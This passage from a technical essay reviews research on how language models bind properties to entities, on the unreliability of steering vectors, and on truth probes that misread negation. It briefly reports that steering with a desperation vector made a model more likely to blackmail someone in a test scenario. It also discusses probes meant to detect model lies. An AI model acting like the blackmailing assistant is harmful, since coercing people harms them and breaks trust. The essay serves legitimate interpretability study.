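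To separate the three, they ran a model on two lists and copied the residual stream at the final token from one run to the other, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Suppose the first list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second list pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The model's answer about the first list then depends on what the copied activation contains:

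| Information in the copied activation | Answer about the first list |
|---|---|
| The answer is in the second pair (positional) | jam |
| The question is about Ann (lexical) | ale |
| The answer is the token "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 groups in the list, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position predicted only about 20 per cent of its answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one, as one would expect if the tags for neighbouring groups lie close together along a line.

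Which of the other two methods the model uses depends on word order, because a transformer's attention can't draw on later words. In "Tim loves tea", information about Tim can reach the residual stream at "tea", so when asked what Tim loves, the model can find "tea" by searching for information about Tim. Information about tea can't reach the stream at "Tim", because "Tim" comes first. To answer who loves tea, the model instead uses a pointer to "Tim" that it computed earlier.

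A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would have the same effect in this experiment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated it with an answer, "cod", that was not in the first list. Copying the activation at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", so the activation held a pointer, which could not find "cod" in the first list. When they copied the activation one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model answered "cod".

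They then combined the three methods in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by position, the word in the question and the pointer, respectively. N is a bell curve centred on p, and it is wider when p is in the middle of the list. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary along the list.

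On one task, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. A version that used only position and put all the probability on one group scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. That version understates how well position alone can predict the probabilities, since a bell curve around the right position, without the other two methods, scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

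The balance between these methods changes in longer texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical method weakened, and position became nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Editing only the positional tag therefore gives good control over a short list but poor control over the middle of a long one.

A model can do all this without keeping a complete record of the scene in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects move between boxes, probes Llama 3.1 70B at the final token for the contents of every box, and finds no consistent record there. The model seems to leave the information at the tokens where it arose and look it up when a question requires it, so there may be no single vector that an engineer could edit to change who has what.

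### A grid of things and relations

In most of these texts each thing has only one property, and in the texts about countries, occupations and foods, the kind of word reveals the relation. Ordinary texts are often less helpful, since a person may come from one city and live in another. Smolensky's flat bindings failed when a text mixed several relations, as with John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that language models handle such texts with tags that have two coordinates, one for the thing and one for the relation. In one of their texts the tags form this grid:

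| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, Dai and colleagues could read both coordinates with almost no error from two to five dimensions of a middle layer's activations at the city names. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a grid like the table.

To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers asked analogy questions, such as: if Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose? The model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose", and find the city in the cell where they meet, Berlin. Shifting the relation coordinate of the example city by one column lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the city in the next column. Shifting the person coordinate likewise moved the answer to the next row. Disturbing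 the activations within the grid's dimensions made the model much less accurate, while equal disturbances in random dimensions had little effect.

The coordinates reflect meaning as well as order of appearance. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar coordinates. This could cause mistakes when a text gives different answers for two similar relations.

The grid also seems to keep its shape but shift to another part of the space when the subject of the text changes. A method for reading the coordinates in texts about one subject, such as cities, often worked badly in texts about another, but adding the average difference between the two sets of activations largely fixed this. An engineer would therefore need to recalibrate the method for each subject. Nearly all of the test material came from language models or templates, and Dai and colleagues don't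 know how well the grid describes activations from ordinary human writing.

### Why do networks learn to bind?

Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that a network's abilities would have the same gaps as its experience. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested something close to this by training small networks from scratch on data of varying diversity. In their main task, a network sees three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new example, and has to supply the third. To test whether the network represents the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them, Li and Webb swapped the average activations for the two roles and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

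The network almost never switched when trained on 200 examples and always switched when trained on 100,000 or more. The number of different tokens also affected the switching rate. With a vocabulary of 100 and two patterns, the rate was 5 per cent, but training on ten patterns raised it to 95 per cent.

In another version, each token filled only one of the roles in training, so the network could learn which tokens were A's and which were B's instead of learning the pattern. It scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary test questions, yet exchanging the roles had almost no effect. The network thus showed behavioural systematicity without representational systematicity. Some networks with small vocabularies developed separate roles when training continued long after they had mastered the task.

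Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a binding task. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a network should answer "tall". When tokens could be either names or properties, exchanging the tags changed the answer every time, but when each token had a fixed role, it did so only 44 per cent of the time.

The network's architecture mattered much less. A simple network without attention developed tags as reliably as a transformer, although its input did have a separate position for each token. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data is the main cause. This counters the claim that networks cannot acquire such mechanisms, but it also supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that nothing in the architecture guarantees them. It is uncertain how far the result applies to large language models, because the networks in this study learned only some of the mechanisms that other researchers have found in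 them.

In chat training, the assistant is nearly always the one who refuses. If a property almost always has the same owner, training does little to make a network represent the two separately. A refusal vector might therefore include something about being the assistant, which would be a risk for safety work. This is speculation, but researchers could check it by building the vector from stories in which other characters refuse.

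### Whose property does a steering vector change?

In the earlier example of the red square and the blue circle, an engineer might want to make only the square blue. Adding (blue − red) at the first colour token does this by turning red + t₀ into blue + t₀. Adding it at all four tokens also makes the square blue, but it turns the circle's colour into 2 × blue − red + t₁ and adds colour information to both shape tokens. Every token receives the same vector, so the differences between tokens don't change, and the vector contains no information about which object was the target.

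Contrastive activation addition has the same limitation within the model's reply. When the model summarizes the dishonest salesman's letter, whether the honesty vector affects the assistant or the salesman depends on how the later layers interpret the direction at each token.

Few published experiments seem to test this directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built vectors for 171 emotions from stories in which a character feels the emotion, and separate vectors from dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which they varied the two speakers' emotions independently.

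Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, rather than using one set of directions for the human and another for the assistant. The vector for the assistant's emotion during its own turn was very similar to the vector for the human's emotion during the human's turn. Both were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking. The same division appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

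If steering follows the same division, a "present speaker" vector added throughout the assistant's reply should act on the assistant. Inside a story the assistant is telling, it might act on whichever character is talking. But these results come from reading activations, so they don't show what adding the vectors would do.

The model also binds emotions to people who are not taking part in the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both people again. Each time a person was mentioned again, the activations in the later layers showed that person's emotion and not the other's. The model seems to retrieve the emotion at that point, much as it retrieves the contents of a box.

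Researchers found no convincing sign of a direction that tracks a character's emotion at every token. A probe trained to find one did well on held-out dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Adding an emotion vector at every token of a reply therefore creates a constant representation of the emotion, whereas the model may normally retrieve the emotion only when it is relevant.

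In their steering experiments, vectors built from stories about fictional characters changed the assistant's own behavior. For example, adding the desperation vector made the assistant more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. The vector evidently did not tie the emotion to the characters, as it might have if it included information about them.

The other experiment shows that an engineer can choose which thing steering affects by choosing which tokens to steer. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. The ratings ranged from about 580 for helping to defraud elderly people to about 2,470 for being trusted with something important. They then steered only at the tokens that named half of the activities. The vector for "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities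 by 212 points on average, and the vector for "hostile" lowered them by 303. Since the model was comparing steered activities with unsteered ones in the same prompt, the effect must have stayed at least partly with the intended activities.

Choosing the tokens is harder in ordinary text, because the engineer has to find every token that concerns the salesman, including each "he" and "his". By the middle layers, attention may also have copied information about him to other tokens, where the intervention will miss it. Feng and Steinhardt found that the tag for a name was also present at the following token, so they had to change both.

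The kind of property may matter too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering works well for dispositions that affect how a model speaks, such as sycophancy, but poorly for supplying facts. A vector for Marie Curie could shift the style of the text without adding facts about what she did. Similarly, an honest tone is a disposition of the speaker, whereas the salesman's honesty is a fact about the scene. If this distinction holds, steering at every token should mostly affect the speaker. Engineers usually want that effect, but such steering would be a poor way to change what the model represents about anyone else.

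A direct test would use a text with one honest and one dishonest character, and add the honesty vector at every token, only at one character's tokens, or only in the assistant's reply. In each case, researchers would ask the assistant about both characters and measure whether its own statements became more truthful. If steering only the reply made the assistant describe the dishonest character as honest, the vector would have made the answer less accurate by applying honesty to the character instead of the assistant.

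## Does a steering vector work on inputs it was not built from?

An engineer builds a steering vector from a few hundred examples, then uses it on new prompts. If the network represents the target concept with a part that stays the same across contexts, the vector should work on those prompts too. If the representation varies with context, as Smolensky argued, a vector averaged over one set of contexts may have little effect in another, or even steer the model in the wrong direction.

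Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built CAA vectors from 40 datasets about behaviours and attitudes such as power-seeking, sycophancy and political belief, and kept half of each dataset for testing. They used two chat models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5.

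### Measuring steerability

Every question in these datasets has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log odds of one token over the other. Tan and colleagues took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from α = −1.5 to α = 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope the steerability.

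Suppose the logit difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 as the steering strength α increases by 3 units, from its lowest value to its highest. The slope is 3/3 = 1, so each extra unit of α multiplies the odds of the target answer by e, or about 2.7. A negative slope means steering towards a behaviour makes it less likely.

### How often steering backfires

Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, even when the test questions had the same format as the training questions. Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, and for several behaviours almost half of the slopes were negative. The average effect can be positive even when some slopes are negative. If steering raises the log odds by 3 on one question and lowers them by 1 on another, the mean effect is an increase of 1. For some behaviours, such as a preference for immediate rewards, the questions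 formed two separate clusters, so few questions had an effect close to the average.

Some of the variation came from the format. Even with the answer letters randomized, the models were easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter was "B" for one kind of corrigibility and "A" for a dataset about self-awareness. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. For many behaviours, most of the variation remained unexplained.

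### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors under new instructions. In the dataset about being watched, for example, they told the model either that humans were watching it or that humans were not. They put this statement in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or at the start of the user's message.

Vectors that worked in the original setting mostly still worked after the change. The rank correlation between steerability before and after was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means an unchanged ranking. But steerability fell on average, especially in Qwen, and for several behaviours a reasonable change to the prompt made the vector fail.

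Transfer was worse when the new instructions had a large effect on the model's behaviour before any steering. The correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but the pattern is a problem for engineers, who mostly want to steer models towards things they don't normally do. When Tan and colleagues built a fresh vector in each setting, the vectors were also less similar in direction the more the model's behaviour differed between the settings, with much stronger correlations of −0.63 and −0.86. Smolensky predicted roughly this for his subtraction.

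These tests provide better evidence about the linear representation hypothesis than tests on familiar inputs do. Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region, as Tan and colleagues point out, so success close to the training examples is weak evidence that one direction represents a concept everywhere. Their results suggest that one direction works fairly well across prompts for some behaviours and badly for others. All the tests used single questions, which are easier than long conversations, where the meaning of a direction may shift.

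### Do better training prompts help?

Building an unreliable vector from better prompts might make it more reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds of prompt on the same Llama model, with 36 datasets from the same collection. Each kind had at least one of three additions: an answer, an opening instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. A prompt with none of these would be useless, because the versions for and against the behaviour would be identical.

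All seven kinds of prompt moved the model in the right direction on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3 to 50 per cent of them in individual datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports 29 to 43 per cent, depending on the kind of prompt. The share was between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent in the six most steerable datasets. In the six least steerable it was about half, so the direction of the effect was no better than chance.

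A shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the cause. Braun found that in most datasets, 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, and the steering experiments used 250.

The seven kinds of prompt produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines between pairs ranging from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. The vectors still tended to succeed on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8. They agreed much less on individual questions, and some tended to fail where others succeeded. Two vectors for the same behaviour could therefore have similar average results but fail for different users.

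### Predicting which behaviours will respond

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs that an engineer can check before steering. One is disagreement among the contrast pairs. In the worked example at the start, the two pairs had the differences (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), and each has a cosine of 0.90 with their mean, (2, 1, 2). The differences (6, −3, 1) and (−2, 5, 3) have the same mean and so give the same steering vector, but their average cosine with it is only 0.46, and it is not closely aligned with either difference. Behaviours whose pairs agreed more were easier to steer, and steering backfired on fewer of their questions.

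The other warning sign is overlap between the training activations with and without the behaviour. Braun and colleagues measured how far each activation lay along the steering vector, and found that the two groups were distinct for behaviours that were easy to steer but overlapped for those that were hard to steer.

Choosing prompts that make the pairs agree may not improve steering. In Braun's thesis, instructions and worked examples raised the agreement between pairs, in some cases so much that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Agreement may reflect how the network represents a behaviour, which rewording the training prompts wouldn't change.

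Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for predictors in six newer models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Here |v|² is the squared length of the difference-in-means vector, and the total variance of a class is the sum of the variances of all its coordinates. In the worked example, |v|² is 9 and the total variances are 6 for the sycophantic answers and 2 for the others, so the ratio is 9/8, or about 1.1. Across models, datasets and layers, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets or layers.

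To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations by adding randomly selected other directions to a known concept direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference-in-means vector recovered the known direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other concepts present and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. The researchers infer that steering works to the extent that the vector matches the concept's direction.

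But artificial data of this kind always contain a right direction. In a real network, a low ratio could also mean that the behaviour has no single direction, in which case better examples wouldn't help and the engineer would need another method. The ratio also describes a whole dataset, so an engineer can't use it to predict which prompts steering will fail on.

### Does a method carry over to other models?

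Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the behaviour and much less on the model. The rank correlation in steerability between their two models was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with the changed ones.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences between them, though it didn't test CAA. It studied methods that compress a task, such as giving a word's opposite or naming a country's capital, into a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, on prompts with ten worked examples. Researchers add it to the residual stream. A task vector is a complete activation from a prompt with five worked examples, and it replaces the activation at one layer. If either vector captures the task,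 the model should be able to do the task without any examples.

Da Silva and colleagues compared the steered models with the same models when the prompt did contain five examples. The table gives the share of combinations of model and task in which steering reached at least half, or at least 90 per cent, of the accuracy with examples:

| Method | At least half | At least 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
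| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings for each case | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

The method for building function vectors assumes that a few attention heads carry the information about the task. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model.

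These results are consistent with those of Tan and colleagues. Behaviours can rank in the same order in two models even if one model responds far more strongly than the other, and a vector for an attitude may carry over more easily than one for a task. But success on two or three models is weak evidence that a steering method will work on another.

### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a model toward a concept with prompting it to bring the concept up, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0. An answer that discussed the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the question would therefore score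 0.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average, and steering with a difference-in-means vector scored 0.239. The larger model responded much better to prompts than the smaller one, but it was no easier to steer. As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the answers became less relevant to the instruction, whichever method produced the vector.

The same difference-in-means vectors were among the best detectors of the concepts. Given a text with the concept and a text without it, they would rank the one with the concept higher about 94 per cent of the time. Linear probes detected the concepts equally well but steered even worse, with a score of 0.098. *The Geometry of Truth* found a similar gap between detecting a concept and changing it, but on far fewer concepts.

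A better way of finding the vector closes part of the gap. When Wu and colleagues trained a vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write text containing it, the score rose to 0.543. In the same study, sparse autoencoders, which learn to split activations into many concept directions without labelled examples, scored only 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so the ranking of steering methods is still in dispute.

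The benchmark may put steering at a disadvantage, because many of its concepts are close to single words or narrow topics, whereas steering seems to work best on dispositions such as sycophancy. Prompts also have a weakness, since users can often find inputs that override them. But anyone who proposes steering as a safety measure should have to show that it works at least as well as a plain instruction.

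### Refusal across languages

Refusal provides some of the best evidence that a direction can still work after a large change of context. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computed a refusal direction from English prompts and tested whether it also controls refusal in other languages. A second experiment tested directions computed from three non-English languages that differ in family and script. The directions transferred across languages, which suggests that the representation of refusal is largely independent of the words used to make the request. If the network had learned to refuse separately in each language, there would be no reason for an English direction to work in the others.

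The finding covers "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses harmful requests reliably. It may not hold for languages with little training data, which *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines. That paper also notes that what a model ought to refuse can vary with culture and law, so a shared refusal direction wouldn't guarantee agreement about when to refuse. Steering can also have side effects even when its intended effect transfers, and Yang and colleagues found larger ones outside English.

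### The same push from different starting points

Part of the variation between inputs is a matter of arithmetic. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, for example that it should answer as a narcissist would. In their account, steering changes how strongly the model believes this before it has read the prompt, and worked examples in the prompt then count as evidence. In log odds, the two effects simply add up:

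log [p / (1 − p)] = b + aα + cNᵏ

Here p is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, b is the baseline, a is the effect of one unit of steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt and c is their weight. The exponent k is less than 1, so each example adds less than the one before.

A constant push in log odds has very different effects on the probability. A push of 2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4:

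| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 50% | 1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 99% | 99 | 732 | 99.9% |

The same vector adds 38 percentage points in the middle row and less than one in the last. The plot of probability against steering strength is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A small change at the top can still matter for safety. A vector that raises the refusal rate for a harmful request from 99 to about 99.86 per cent makes little visible difference on a graph, but it cuts failures from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 730.

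The formula also predicts sudden changes. With b = −4, a = 2, c = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the behaviour becomes more likely than not without steering once 0.5√N exceeds 4, which happens after 64 examples. Steering away from the behaviour with α = −1 raises this threshold to 144 examples, and steering towards it with α = 1 lowers it to 16. Near a threshold, a slightly longer prompt or a slightly stronger vector can change most of the answers.

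Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas and up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted it to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at the others. These predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The formula failed at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in at least one other model, Phi-4-mini.

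This can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues already measured steerability in log odds. On that scale, the formula predicts the same slope for every question, but they found slopes that varied widely and were often negative. The two results are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many questions. It therefore predicts the average effect of steering across many prompts, but not whether steering will have the opposite effect on a particular prompt.

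### Why might one vector help some inputs and hinder others?

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, try to explain why the effect of steering differs between individual inputs. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions that add up, but allow those directions to overlap (superposition).

Take one prompt with the activation h, and let h* be an activation that would lead to a fluent answer expressing the concept. The difference d = h* − h is the ideal push for that prompt, and Gao and colleagues call its direction the axis. Any steering vector v then splits into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it:

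v = (v·d / d·d) d + off-axis part

Suppose the steering vector is (2, 1, 2) again, and the ideal push for some prompt is (3, 0, 0). The part of the steering vector along the ideal push is (2, 0, 0), and the off-axis part is (0, 1, 2), with length about 2.2. If the ideal push for another prompt is (4, 2, 4), the same steering vector has no off-axis part, because the two point in the same direction.

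Gao and colleagues summarize the off-axis directions by a plane. This lets them describe a steering vector like a point on a cylinder, by its distance along the axis, its distance from the axis and its angle around it, which gives the hypothesis its name. At some angles the off-axis part contains more of the target concept and helps the steering, while at others it consists mostly of competing concepts, which interfere with the target. They argue that an engineer who knows v and d can estimate the size of the off-axis part but can't tell whether it will help, because the same d can be made from different combinations of concepts. For instance, if the concept directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a push of (2, 2) could be 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) or 2 × (1, 1).

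They tested the hypothesis with 100 of the AxBench concepts, on a small Gemma model and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the off-axis part of a vector, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. Some of this may be because shrinking part of a vector makes the whole vector shorter. In another test, prompts whose ideal pushes were similar did not need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.03). They also mapped the surroundings of individual prompts in detail and found that the angles that helped at one strength generally helped at others.

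The mathematics supports less than Gao and colleagues claim. If several vectors add up to d, their components at right angles to d must sum to zero, so the cancellation they emphasize between the off-axis parts of the concepts in d is true by definition. The estimate of the off-axis part is also only an upper limit on the part that matters, because most of its length may lie outside the plane.

Their proof of unpredictability has a bigger gap. It shows that the effect can't be predicted from v and d alone, but an engineer also has the model's full activations and the weights of its later layers, which together determine the output. The proof doesn't rule out that a predictor using them could succeed.

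The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. They suggest that a fixed vector's effect depends on details of the prompt that neither its average effect nor the ideal push captures. This would also explain why Braun's vectors, built from different kinds of prompt, had similar average effects but failed on different questions, since each vector would have had its own off-axis part.

If steering fails because the vector has missed the concept's direction, as Bhattarai and Alhanai argue, better vectors should make it reliable. Gao and colleagues argue instead that the ideal vector differs from prompt to prompt, so any fixed vector will be wrong for some of them. However, steering backfired on only 3 per cent of the questions in Braun and colleagues' best dataset, so for some behaviours a fixed vector suits nearly every prompt in a narrow format. Gao and colleagues also question whether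 separation between the classes predicts steerability, citing *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which found no reliable link between the two.

Researchers could test the two explanations by improving the vector for a single behaviour, for instance with the training method from AxBench, and counting the questions on which it still shifts the model's answer the wrong way. No one has yet found a predictor that works for individual prompts, so an engineer has to run the model with and without the vector to find out whether steering will backfire on a particular prompt.

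## Does a concept direction keep its meaning under negation and in long conversations?

When a concept direction fails on a new prompt, the network may represent the concept differently there, or the direction may never have represented it. Truth is a good concept for telling these explanations apart, because researchers know whether each test sentence is true and can reverse the answer by adding "not". A reliable truth direction could also help detect lies or steer a model towards honesty.

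### Probes that misread "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes that other researchers had proposed for detecting a model's lies. The probes were small nonlinear neural networks, trained on activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30B to separate true from false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on scientific facts, which were left out of their training.

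Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The probes scored between 37 and 41 per cent. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

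A score well below chance means the probes detected a real feature that "not" doesn't reverse. Suppose a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" responds to whether the city and the country go together. It will give a low reading to "Paris is not in Australia", which is true, and a high one to "Paris is not in France", which is false.

Many properties coincide with truth in a set of simple statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include being both true and free of negation, being commonly believed, and being either true or asserted in textbooks. More varied training data can rule some of these out. But researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, and almost all such statements are true if and only if people commonly believe them.

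### Two directions and four cases

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one:

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, which contains "not". t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction whose sign depends on polarity. μ is the mean over statements with the same topic and polarity, so it includes any constant effect of the word "not".

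For an invented example in two dimensions, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2). A difference-in-means probe built from affirmative statements then points along t_G + t_P, or (1, 2). The table gives its reading in all four cases, next to that of a probe along t_G alone:

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | h − μ | Affirmative probe | General probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
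| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong. Its reading of a true negated statement is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so everything depends on which of the two vectors is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, it reads 0 for both, and if t_P is longer, it inverts. Negated statements separate along t_G − t_P, so averaging the directions from affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

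Steering with the affirmative direction fails in the same way. Adding (2, 4) to the activation for "Paris is in Australia" gives (1, 2), the activation for a true affirmative statement. Adding it to the activation for "Paris is not in France" gives (1, 6). A true negated statement has (1, −2), so steering corrects the first coordinate but moves the second further from the correct value.

### An interaction, but between which concepts?

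The term τ·p·t_P cannot be a sum of one contribution from truth and one from polarity. The first and last rows of the table sum to (0, 4), and the two middle rows sum to (0, −4). Each pair contains one true statement, one false, one affirmative and one negated, so the totals would be equal if truth and polarity contributed separately. Equal totals were the reason a red square beside a blue circle could not be distinguished from a blue square beside a red circle. But the network does distinguish these pairs of statements, so it must encode how truth and polarity combine, as Smolensky's products encode how a filler and a role combine.

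However, τ·p itself indicates whether the city is in the country, whatever the sentence claims. It equals 1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the two sentences about Australia. The essay *How well do truth probes generalise?* suggests that some models may represent "close association", as between Beijing and China, rather than the truth that researchers hope to find.

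Whether a representation counts as additive depends on which concepts a researcher treats as basic. If the basic concepts are "this sentence is true" and "this city is in this country", the activation is the sum of the two, and polarity is their interaction. The same issue arose with the Othello network, where discs were easy to read as "mine" or "yours" but not as black or white.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on their model that, according to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), finds one direction for truth and another for polarity, then combines the two readings. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it correctly classified 94 per cent of simple statements and 95 per cent of cases in which the language model had answered truthfully or lied in a realistic scenario. Logistic regression was correct in 79 per cent of those scenarios. *Social Priors*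 (2026) fitted t_G on the larger Qwen3-32B, where it separated true from false perfectly among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

These results show that a direction can keep its meaning under negation, but not that t_G is a single part of the network. According to a reply to a reader's question, t_G might still be a combination of other features, and only tests on many more kinds of input could give confidence that it isn't.

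### How the truth direction develops across layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe at every layer and tested each on nine tasks, which call for different amounts of work:

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
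| F1 | Recall one fact and negate it | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany. |
| F5 | Keep two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. |
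| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones scores 0.

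In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. But on the negated statements of F1, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means their predictions were inverted. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both.

The lengths of t_G and t_P explain this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. If Bürger and colleagues' formula holds, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths, so t_P was about twice as long as t_G, as in the worked example. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern occurs in a transitional stage of the computation, and that Bürger and colleagues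 happened to choose a layer in the middle of it.

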